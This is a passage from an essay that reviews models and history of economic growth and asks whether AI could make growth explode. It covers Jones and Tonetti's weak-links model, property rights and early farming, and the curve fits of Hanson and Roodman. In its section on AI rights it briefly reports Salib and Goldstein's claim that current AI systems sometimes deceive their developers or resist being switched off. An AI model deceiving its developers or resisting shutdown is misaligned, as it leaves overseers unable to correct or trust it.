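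These results also depend heavily on the assumptions. The 87% falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with an elasticity of 0.5. A figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for almost all productivity growth. A language model's guesses about past automation are a weak basis for such an important number, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic".

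### Simulated futures

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They simulate this loop with two speeds of improvement.

On the slow path, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

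On the fast path, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Simulated growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

On the slow path, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. The two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures from that period couldn't show which one was true.

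Jones showed newer results in slides for a May 2026 talk. Growth on the slow path is about 0.1 percentage points higher than in March. On the fast path, growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 13%, a rate at which income doubles in under six years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says growth reaches 13% in 2040 and reports that the newer draft uses an elasticity of 0.2.

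So far, the American economy has not followed the fast path. Output per hour is growing at about 2.1% a year, less than half that simulation's starting rate.

The slow path is not a firm prediction of modest growth either. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate measure of how strong the feedback loop is:

feedback strength ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

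Here the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the result is above one, growth eventually explodes, as long as no tasks stay human forever. The slow path gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or 0.98, and the fast path gives about 2. An automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would bring the slow path to one. Growth can end up very high even below one. Jones and Tonetti's more exact value for the slow path is 0.95, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, but the economy would approach that rate too slowly for it to make much difference this century.

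### The pace of automation

Critics of these forecasts mostly accept that weak links exist but disagree about how quickly AI will remove them. One critic, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because they think robots will do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour.

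Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much the pace matters. When labour's share of income is steady and other sources of productivity add nothing,

growth of output per person = human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The table uses their elasticity of 0.3 and human improvement of 0.5% a year. It also shows how long automation could continue at each pace if machines start with 81% of tasks and can never do the last 3%.

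| Human tasks automated each year | Growth of output per person | Doubling time | Years until only the last 3% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.9% | 24 years | 109 |
| 4% | 6.2% | 11 years | 46 |
| 10% | 14.8% | 4.7 years | 18 |
| 20% | 29% | 2.4 years | 9 |

An elasticity well below one is therefore compatible with growth of almost 30% a year. But machines would have to take over remaining human tasks about twelve times as fast as they have since 1950, and improve quickly enough to keep labour's share of income steady. If a few essential tasks always needed people, growth that fast would last less than a decade and make people roughly 14 times as rich.

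Jones himself helped build a model in which AI raises growth quickly despite weak links. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume an elasticity of 0.5 and let AI affect only cognitive work. They compare three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each is.

| Scenario | Share of all tasks AI performs | Productivity gain on those tasks | Economic growth in 2030 |
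|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 15.4% |

Much of the growth in the extreme scenario comes from investment, which leaves the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Faster research adds very little by 2030, although the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The 15.4% growth rate is also transitional, because AI cannot keep taking over cognitive tasks at that pace for long. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they do not model robots.

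In their model of AI research, Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises both the structure and the numbers of Jones and Tonetti's model. New ideas in the model improve all machine tasks together, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold everything else back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Its parameters come from data that mostly predate recent progress in AI. Coey acknowledges that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

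The point about targeted research is the strongest of these, because anyone who can speed up a scarce task earns high returns. But high returns do not guarantee quick success. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for them in 2005. He also recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

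Bayesian Investor's forecast depends on physical work following the same trend as software and office work. Bayesian Investor argues that robots already learn well enough and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. This is the least certain step in the argument. A robot that can rewire an old building needs reliable hands as well as good software, and manufacturers have to build millions of them before they affect national output.

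Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Two economists could therefore expect the same AI systems by 2030 and still make very different growth forecasts.

### How growth sped up despite slow tasks

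Farming and industry also left many tasks as slow as before. Early farmers still ground grain by hand, built their own houses and looked after their children. Cheaper cotton did not help nineteenth-century teachers teach a class much faster. Growth still accelerated both times, for different reasons.

In the farming era, total output grew mainly because the population grew. A person can learn almost any task, so twice as many people could grind twice as much grain and build twice as many houses. No task done by people had to limit total output, although a shortage of land still could. Each person's work sped up very little, which is consistent with living standards hardly rising.

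AI could overcome weak links in this way if machine workers were as versatile as people. Doubling their number would then double the supply of every task, as in the fully automated production that Trammell and Korinek describe. But doubling the number of machine workers that could do only office work would not increase the supply of nursing or plumbing.

Industry also raised output per person, so a larger population cannot be the whole explanation. Producers kept finding faster ways to do old tasks. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Farming improved slowly during England's industrial revolution, but US farm productivity grew 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, almost three times as fast as productivity in private business as a whole.

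But machines reached these tasks one after another over two centuries. While cotton and transport improved quickly, most of the English economy did not. Weak links help explain why the industrial mode started so slowly, though they did not stop it from starting. They may also explain why American incomes later grew at a steady 2% instead of accelerating, since each newly mechanised task accounted for less spending as it became cheaper.

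AI might automate the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Engineers had to design separate machines for threshing and spinning, but a single AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can copy it as soon as it works. This is the best reason to think the automation rate could rise far above 1.7% a year, at least for cognitive work.

Coal did not start a new growth mode while it supplied only heat and muscles did most of the work that needed motion. If capable robots take much longer to arrive, cheap cognitive work could likewise make people considerably richer, but there might be no lasting rise in the growth rate until machines can also do most physical work.

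## Institutions and culture that had to be in place

Even a machine that can do every task raises output only if people have good reason to invest in it and are free to use it. Some economists and historians argue that past accelerations could not begin without the right laws and attitudes, even when people already had the necessary techniques. If they are right, AI could be capable of starting a new growth mode years before it does so.

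### Property and the first farms

Foragers understood that plants grow from seeds, and many experimented with cultivation. Yet people took up farming independently no more than about a dozen times. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) attributes this to a lack of private property. In many foraging groups, any member could use the group's land, and everyone shared large amounts of food. Anyone who planted a field would do months of work for a harvest the whole group would eat. About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. The rest of their group harvested it and shared it out, and the two men gave up farming.

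In Bowles and Choi's model, property rights are hard to introduce because they work only if enough people respect them. A family that claims a field gains little and gets into disputes if its neighbours don't accept private ownership. Farming makes property rights easier to defend, because it is easier to establish who owns a field or a goat than who owns a wild herd. Property rights in turn give people a reason to farm.

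This could make farming attractive even if it produced less food. Suppose a family in a village that respects property can gather wild food worth 100, but half the time the food's ownership is unclear and the family loses 40 in the resulting dispute. On average, the family keeps 80. If the same work produces crops worth 90, and ownership is unclear only a tenth of the time, the family keeps 86.

The first farmers probably faced a larger handicap. By Bowles's earlier estimate, they obtained only 63% as much food per hour as foragers. The benefit of fewer disputes would have had to offset that loss of more than a third, unless families replaced only their least rewarding wild foods.

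The model also explains why farming began so rarely. New rules take hold only when enough households happen to try them at once. Suppose each household has a 10% chance of trying them in any generation, and the rules last once half the households follow them. A group of 10 households would reach that point about once in 600 generations, and a group of 20 about once in 140,000. Some villages in south-west Asia had perhaps a hundred households, so chance alone would have taken far too long there. Bowles and Choi suggest that these villagers may have discussed the new rules and adopted them together.

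Several facts support the idea of an obstacle that groups either overcame or did not:

- Of 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers described, 23% got at most 15% of their food from farming and herding, and another 23% got at least 85%. Only 21% were near the middle. If people had simply farmed more as it became more rewarding, mixed economies should have been more common.
- Large parts of Australia suit crops that people elsewhere domesticated early. Farming began in nearby New Guinea at least 7,000 years ago, but Australians continued to forage until Europeans arrived.
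- At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, fishing families probably owned their nets and stores before they grew crops. They seem to have extended existing property rights to fields and trees.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed instead that powerful elites forced foragers to settle and farm. The dates count against this, because the first crops came about 6,000 years before the first state in south-west Asia and more than 6,000 years before the first state in Mexico.

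None of this evidence shows directly who owned what before people could write. In Public Radio East's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), Bowles admits that his account is only an informed theory, and the anthropologist Ian Kuijt says early ownership is difficult to establish. In 2013 Bowles and Choi argued that farming and property developed together, but by 2019 they thought property had usually come first.

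Property looks like a precondition for farming rather than a cause of it. Native Californians owned boats, food stores and bead money, yet they did not farm before Europeans arrived. Property by itself also does not explain why farming populations later grew so much faster than foraging ones.

### Parliament and secure property

According to the Santa Fe Institute, Bowles thinks similar models could apply to the industrial revolution. The best-known institutional explanation of that revolution starts in 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that English kings had until then been able to break their promises to investors. The kings had demanded forced loans, sold monopolies and dismissed judges who opposed them. After 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and judges became more independent,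 so investors could expect the government to respect their property.

Government borrowing supports part of this argument, because it shows that lenders came to trust the state more. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the end of the 1730s.

But lenders' trust in the state is different from the security of farms and workshops. If landowners had feared confiscation before 1688, land should have been cheap relative to the rent it earned, and its price should have jumped once the danger passed. Clark found no such change in English land records from 1540 to 1800. Private property seems to have been fairly secure long before 1688.

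The timing is also a problem. English productivity most likely began to grow around 1600, almost 90 years before the new constitution, and did not clearly speed up until about 1810. Parliament's victory therefore cannot have started the growth, though it may have helped it continue, for example by making civil war less likely.

### Inclusive institutions

More broadly, Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson distinguish inclusive institutions, which give many people secure property and the freedom to enter a trade, from extractive ones, which let a small elite take what others produce. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) compared 64 former colonies. Colonial powers tended to set up extractive institutions where many European settlers died of disease, but where settlers survived, they demanded the protections they had at home. The paper used the settlers' death rates to separate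 the effect of institutions from that of wealth, and found that better institutions greatly raised modern incomes.

The data are weaker than the method. The economist David Albouy (2012) pointed out that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders; the rates for the other 36 came from elsewhere. The study also concerns which countries joined an existing growth mode, as Japan later did, and not how that mode began.

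*The Rise of Europe* (2005), by the same three economists, comes closer to explaining its origin. Between 1500 and 1850, growth in western Europe was concentrated in countries that traded across the Atlantic. In England and the Netherlands, where rulers' powers were already limited, this trade enriched merchants, who then demanded stronger protection for their property. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled much of the trade and took more of the profits.

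This theory better explains growth before 1688, because the merchants became rich before they won their political victories. It also weakens the claim that institutions came first. New trade routes started the process, and growth and institutions improved each other.

### Respect for commerce and belief in progress

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey doubts that secure property can explain the rise of industry, since many societies had secure property and did not industrialise. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010), she argues that people in north-western Europe began to speak of merchants and inventors with respect, so that someone with a new machine or business could hope for honour as well as money. Mokyr makes a related argument that scholars in the Republic of Letters came to believe science could improve ordinary life.

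Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, tested Mokyr's version on 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. A 2024 draft by Almelhem and colleagues, which used 173,031 works, describes the method. An algorithm found 60 topics by looking for words that often occur in the same book, and the economists used these topics to measure how much each book used the language of science, religion or political economy. They also gave each book two other scores, one counting words connected with progress and the other counting industrial terms taken from the indexes of Victorian machinery handbooks.

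Books with more industrial vocabulary became more progress-oriented from the eighteenth century. The change was greatest in books that combined the language of science and political economy, while purely scientific writing remained almost neutral. This fits Mokyr's view that the belief in progress spread beyond scholars to people with practical interests. It is only indirect evidence for McCloskey's view, because writers could praise machines without praising merchants.

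The date of the change is important but uncertain. The abstract of the 2024 draft placed the change in industrial books in the seventeenth century. If the eighteenth century is correct, the new attitude came too late to start English productivity growth, though it could have contributed to the faster growth after 1810. Writers may also have become more optimistic because they could see machines improving. Almelhem and colleagues acknowledge that scientific discoveries, new universities and changes in who wrote books could have affected the language.

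### A takeoff without special institutions

In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) reject all these explanations. They argue that an industrial revolution was bound to happen eventually because people make new things by modifying and combining old ones. The aeroplane, for instance, combined a glider with an internal combustion engine. The more kinds of goods there are, the more combinations people can try.

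In their model, the number of new kinds of goods in each period is

new goods = P × (M ÷ 36 + pairs ÷ 144 + triples ÷ 324 + fours ÷ 576)

M is the number of existing kinds of goods, and the other terms count the possible sets of two, three or four of them. P, which is about 0.0006, reflects how often people succeed. The table uses these values.

| Existing kinds of goods | Possible sets of four | New kinds per period | Growth per period |
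|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 230,300 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3.9 million | 4.4 | 4.4% |
| 200 | 65 million | 70 | 35% |

Growth is slow for a very long time and then explodes, even though the underlying process stays the same. On this view, Britain's role in the industrial revolution was largely an accident.

Koppl and colleagues accept that rulers can discourage invention by seizing what others make. They retell a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor had him killed, because such glass would have made gold worthless. In the model, such predation lowers P, but even a very low P eventually leads to a takeoff.

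Even if that defence is right, institutions would still determine which millennium a takeoff happened in, and probably which country. In the equation, halving P roughly doubles the wait. If a takeoff would otherwise have come after 10,000 years, rulers who halved P would have delayed it by about another 10,000.

The explosion in the model also depends on every combination keeping the same chance of success. A society with 200 kinds of goods has 65 million possible sets of four, and it might not have enough inventors to try them all. The model shows that a takeoff is logically possible without a change in institutions, but not that England's happened that way. It also produces no separate jump in growth from farming.

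### Ownership and liability

AI has an advantage over early industry because the laws its investors rely on already exist. These laws developed along with industry, and they let companies own models and data centres, enforce contracts and raise money by selling shares. Many early industrialists had fewer protections. Britain made limited liability generally available only in 1855, so until then most owners of a failed business risked losing everything they had.

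The rules on harm fit AI less well. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* that the law can influence an AI system only by holding some person or company responsible for it. Assigning responsibility is simple enough when an employee checks the system's work, but harder when an AI agent makes thousands of deals on its own and the developer, the business using it and the customer blame one another. Businesses and insurers may avoid such agents until courts or lawmakers settle who pays.

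### Contracts and property for AI agents

Salib and Goldstein want to go further and give highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They compare company ownership of AI with serfdom and slavery, which made owners rich but held back the economy. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because someone else keeps the proceeds. Owners may also put them to less valuable work. For example, a company is unlikely to let its best model work for a competitor, even if the model would be more valuable there.

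By one estimate, the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's total output by almost 18% and its industrial output by 39% to 86%. An 18% gain is large, but it would come only once, and growth of 3% a year would match it in less than six years.

They accept that these rights would leave people a smaller share of output, since AI systems would keep some of what they produced. If AI systems used half of all output, people would be better off only once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without the rights. If the rights raised growth from 3% to 4% a year, that would take 72 years. If they raised growth from 10% to 15%, it would take about 16.

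One weakness of the comparison with serfs is that developers train their models to want to do the work, while a landlord could not choose what his serfs wanted. Salib and Goldstein answer that this training is unreliable and that current systems sometimes deceive their developers or resist being switched off. These failures are a good reason to worry about safety, but weaker evidence that AI systems would work harder for wages. Prices can also guide machine labour even if the machines have no rights, because a company that rents out its model has reason to sell to whoever pays most.

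A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked on LessWrong whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that people might keep an advantage in producing some goods, and that spending tends to shift towards whatever remains hard to produce. Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend similar rights solely on safety grounds. They argue that without enforceable agreements, people and powerful AI systems would each have reason to disable the other first.

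Faster growth does not seem to require legal standing for AI systems, since a company can already sign contracts and hold property on behalf of the systems it runs. New rights might matter more later, if AI systems ran much of the economy and no person understood their business well enough to act for them.

### The speed of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", by which they mean that people will adopt it gradually, as they did electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their work, Narayanan writes that AI will transform society "over decades".

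Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out an argument in steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use them, and firms and governments change their procedures and laws to suit. Each step depends partly on the others, because developers learn from real use what to improve. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

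Electric power is the main precedent cited for a delay between adopting a technology and gaining much from it. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. They gained more decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Early figures for AI looked similar. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if it made those hours 25% more productive, total productivity would rise by less than 1%.

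Those figures date from 2024, and AI has since become far more capable and more widely used. So far, the lack of a clear acceleration in American productivity supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but slow human tasks could prevent an acceleration even if every firm adopted AI at once. The Mayo Clinic, for example, has adopted more than 250 AI models, yet it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect.

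New firms may not need to wait for old ones to change. A company founded around AI has no old departments to reorganise, much as a new factory could be built for electric motors from the start. It also avoids the problem that Bowles and Choi's first farmers faced, because its methods can be profitable even if no competitor copies them. If such firms produced 1% of output and grew by 40% a year, while the rest of the economy grew by 2%, they would produce half of all output after about 15 years. That would be fast by historical standards but slower than many forecasts of explosive growth. In medicine, law and construction, new firms would need licences and permits before they could compete.

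AI research depends even less on slow adopters. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Second Thoughts contrasts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a company develops far more capable AI mostly inside its own laboratory. AI developers already adopt their own systems faster than their other customers do. Anthropic, for instance, handed a rapidly growing share of its model development to AI during 2026.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that AI itself must improve slowly, but it is less convincing about growth. Hospitals, building sites and government offices would still have to start using better models before those models raised most of the economy's output. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a stronger case on the timing of growth than on the pace of research. Research inside a laboratory also needs a great deal of computing power, and developers need permission to build the facilities that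 provide it.

### Public consent to data centres

American voters and local governments have become much less willing to give that permission. In 2026, at least 50 local ballot measures in 13 states concerned data centres, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 of them, 46 in favour of tighter controls. People objected to data centres' electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure.

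Local efforts to restrict data centers have spread very quickly. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and almost 600 a year later. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) lists at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that Californian authorities had passed or proposed since June.

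These counts make the immediate effect look larger than it is. Many of the measures are short pauses that give officials time to write rules. Memphis rejected an 18-month moratorium in a tied vote and then passed one of 135 days. Boise banned very large data centres when nobody had applied to build one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a wider trend of governments acting before developers propose a project. Developers can also build elsewhere, and sales of AI computing power were still growing quickly in mid-2026.

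State-wide limits would be harder to avoid. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* that state bills were struggling to pass even as local restrictions succeeded. New York has since introduced a moratorium on the largest new data centres. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that by December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor.

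Canal and railway companies faced similar opposition from landowners. Parliament solved the problem by passing acts that let the companies buy the land they needed, usually at a price that compensated the owners. AI developers have inherited the property law and capital markets of the industrial era, but local consent has to be won again for each new technology. They might win it by paying for new power supplies or sharing revenue with the towns where they build. If they fail in America, they may build in other countries, which would affect where an acceleration began more than whether it happened.

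## Fitted curves compared with models of causes

The best-known long-range forecasts of growth leave out laws, customs and local consent. Some forecasters use curve-fitting, in which they fit a mathematical curve to past output and extend it into the future. Others use mechanism-based models, whose equations represent the causes of growth, so they can change one cause and calculate the result. Both methods have produced forecasts of extremely fast growth, but only the mechanism-based models include a role for AI in that growth.

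### Hanson's combined exponentials

Hanson's growth modes come from a fitted curve. Each mode grows exponentially by itself, and in his preferred fit he joined an old mode to a new one with the formula

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

The power *a* sets how sharply the economy switches. If *a* is 1, output is the sum of the two modes. If *a* is very large, output follows whichever mode is larger, and the growth rate jumps. If *a* is close to zero, the switch is very slow.

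Hanson fitted this equation to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. The power came to 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson takes a power above one to mean that the new mode replaced the old, and below one that the two complemented each other. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms.

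In this formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. With Hanson's values, the weight of farming rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings at the farming rate. For industry, the same change takes about 430 years, or 68 doublings at the industrial rate, and is centred on 2020. Much of today's non-farm economy would therefore have to belong to the "old" mode, so it is hard to equate the two modes with farms and factories.

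This fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for a plain sum of four exponentials. The best hyperbola, a curve that accelerates continuously, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But both of Hanson's curves have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so some of their advantage comes from flexibility. The errors of Hanson's curves are also far smaller than the uncertainty in the ancient population estimates.

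Hanson tested both of his fits by using only data up to 1900 to forecast the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. He concluded that such fits predict growth rates better than dates. But his preferred formula implies that the world economy should be growing by almost 6% this year, nearly twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast.

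### Roodman's random histories

The researcher David Roodman fitted a single accelerating process to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model,

growth rate = s × output^B, plus random shocks

Here s is a constant. Growth is steady if B is zero and accelerates if B is positive. Roodman's estimate of B, about 0.55, means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. A shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also slows its later growth.

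Roodman then simulated 10,000 histories. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he started the simulations from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he explains that the infinity shows that something missing from the model must eventually become important; he does not take it literally.

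Roodman's model does less well around the industrial revolution. When he fitted it only to earlier data, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. Output since 1990 has been unexpectedly low. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past in a way his model cannot fully capture. A smooth path to infinity in 2047 would require output to double between 2019 and about 2028. That is growth of 8% a year, more than twice as fast as now.

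### Causes that a curve leaves out

Neither curve includes AI as a variable. Hanson suggested computers that replace workers as one way the economy might grow as fast as his curve projects, and Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another explosion in growth. These are reasonable guesses, but they are not derived from the curves.

A curve also can't show whether the cause of past growth still operates. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since the birth of Jesus. Apparently joking, they predicted that population would become infinite last month, on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half, because richer parents have fewer children. The curve had no term for parents' decisions, so it could not have shown that growth would slow.

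Fitted curves and models of causes overlap somewhat. Roodman shows that his curve is a special case of standard growth models in which people reinvest output in every input, including technology. Suppose labour, machines, skills and technology all double. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises fourfold. If people keep reinvesting at the same rate, each input then triples and output rises another ninefold, to 36 times its original level.

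Roodman also simulated a version in which growth uses up natural resources. Output again explodes, but then collapses. Both versions can produce a past like ours, so a forecaster cannot use the past to choose between them.

### Garfinkel's challenge

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He argued that the data are too poor to establish this, and he questioned whether growth was accelerating at all before industrialization.

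Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that the counterpart of Roodman's B was between −0.2 and 0.5. Zero would mean steady growth and 0.5 considerable acceleration, so the figures are compatible with both. He put little weight even on this result, because many of the population figures are guesses. Growth sped up after 1500, possibly because new crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, gave population a one-time boost. Garfinkel also doubted that one equation could describe foragers, farmers and industrial workers.

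Roodman replied that Garfinkel had not offered an explicit statistical model, and he made the same criticism of Hanson's paper. To calculate which of two explanations makes the data more likely, one has to state how large the random deviations from each are likely to be, and whether a deviation in one century affects the next. Roodman added that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, because strict proportionality requires a B of one, while any B above zero eventually leads to an explosion.

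Roodman is right about the method, but even with a better method, the figures for ancient populations are still guesses. He also conceded that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and his model's failure in the nineteenth century is good evidence of at least one.

A simple calculation by one of Garfinkel's readers counts against a constant growth rate throughout the farming era. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have risen about 13,000-fold. Kremer's figures imply that population grew only about 40-fold over those years. Growth was therefore faster late in the farming era than early on, but a single jump as farming spread could explain this as well as continuous acceleration could.

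### The argument from ignorance

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that another acceleration is plausible whether growth sped up continuously or in jumps. Someone in 1700 who projected the growth of the previous thousand years forward would have failed to predict the industrial revolution, and a forecaster who projects the past century's growth forward could miss another acceleration in the same way.

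In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson used this kind of argument to answer an objection to a colleague's forecasts. The colleague had estimated about a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2050, and about an 80% chance by 2100. Those estimates would be far too high if economic history gave strong reasons to expect growth of 3% a year until 2100, but Davidson found no such reasons.

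The argument is sound in that past accelerations mean nobody can rule out another, but they do not make one likely or connect it with AI. The same reasoning would apply to nuclear fusion or to an invention nobody has thought of, and it does not rule out a slowdown. A forecast about AI needs some account of what AI would change.

### Galor and Weil's industrial takeoff

The economists Oded Galor and David Weil explain how the farming era could have led to industry without an outside shock. Their model starts with the feedback between people and ideas, but for a long time technology improves so slowly that parents gain nothing by educating their children.

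Once technology changes fast enough, schooling becomes worthwhile, because educated workers adapt more easily to new methods. They also improve technology faster, which makes schooling still more valuable. Growth then accelerates after centuries of little apparent change.

Schooling also ends the population boom. In the model,

number of children = share of time parents spend on children ÷ (time to raise one child + time to school one child)

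Very poor parents must spend most of their time earning enough to eat, so a higher income at first lets them have more children. Once they are comfortably above subsistence, they spend a constant share of their time on children. If that share is 30% and each child takes 10% of their time, they have three children. If schooling adds another 5% per child, they have two. Population growth slows, and income per person rises.

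The evidence that schooling triggered the industrial acceleration is weak. Literacy did not predict growth in the French cities that Squicciarini and Voigtländer studied. The theory also doesn't explain the agricultural acceleration, because it starts with people who already farm.

The first part of the theory applies easily to AI, with machine workers in place of people and training in place of schooling, but the part about falling birth rates does not. Parents pay for each child's schooling separately, while a developer pays to train a model once, however many copies it runs. If training costs as much as running 1,000 copies for a year, it doubles the first-year cost per copy when the developer runs 1,000 copies, but adds only 0.1% when it runs a million. A developer with a fixed number of computers must still choose between training better models and running more copies, but the choice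 becomes easier as the number of computers grows.

### Growiec's hardware and software

Growiec covers farming, industry and the digital era in one framework by dividing production into hardware and software. Hardware includes muscles, draught animals and machines, while software includes human thought and computer programs. A machine can replace muscles and a program can replace thought, but more hardware cannot easily make up for a lack of software, or the reverse.

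In this account, science expanded software long before digital computing did. The table shows why expansions of hardware and software might need to alternate. It uses invented amounts and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two.

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engines replace muscles | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Science and education catch up | 10 | 10 | 10 |
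| AI makes software plentiful | 10 | 1,000 | 19.8 |
| Robots and other machines catch up | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

AI software alone would almost double output in this example, but further growth would depend on machines that can carry out its instructions. The framework therefore predicts that robots will determine how much AI adds to growth.

Growiec's order of events fits the English evidence fairly well, because science was advancing when productivity began to grow around 1600, long before steam engines mattered. But the model is hard to disprove with history alone, because its two categories leave room for interpretation. Farming, for instance, depended on knowledge of plants and seasons as well as on the energy in crops.

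### Epoch AI's GATE and a survey of models

GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, focuses on the next transition. In the model, society divides its output between consumption and investment, which includes computers and research on chips and software. Faster chips and better software raise the effective amount of computing power. As this passes a series of thresholds, AI takes over more tasks and output rises, leaving more to invest. Building faster costs more, which slows the process.

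GATE shows which assumptions a forecast needs. The most important is how much computing power full automation would take, which nobody has measured because the AI systems in question do not exist yet. Trammell and Korinek note that GATE and a similar model predict near-complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid growth, but they call some elements of these models speculative.

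Their own survey puts many growth models into a common notation and asks what happens when AI automates different parts of the economy. One of their formulas applies when production is fully automated and natural resources are the only fixed factor:

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

If technology improves by 1% a year and capital's share of income is 33%, a similar formula gives growth of 1.5% a year today, with no population growth. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so full automation could raise capital's share to 95%. Growth would then be 20% a year, even with technology improving no faster. The formula assumes that resources keep their 5% share. If they became scarcer and took a larger share, growth would slow.

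Automating research alone has much less certain effects:

- If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom's American estimates imply, and the population grows by 1% a year, the long-run growth of technology rises only from 0.33% to 0.5%.
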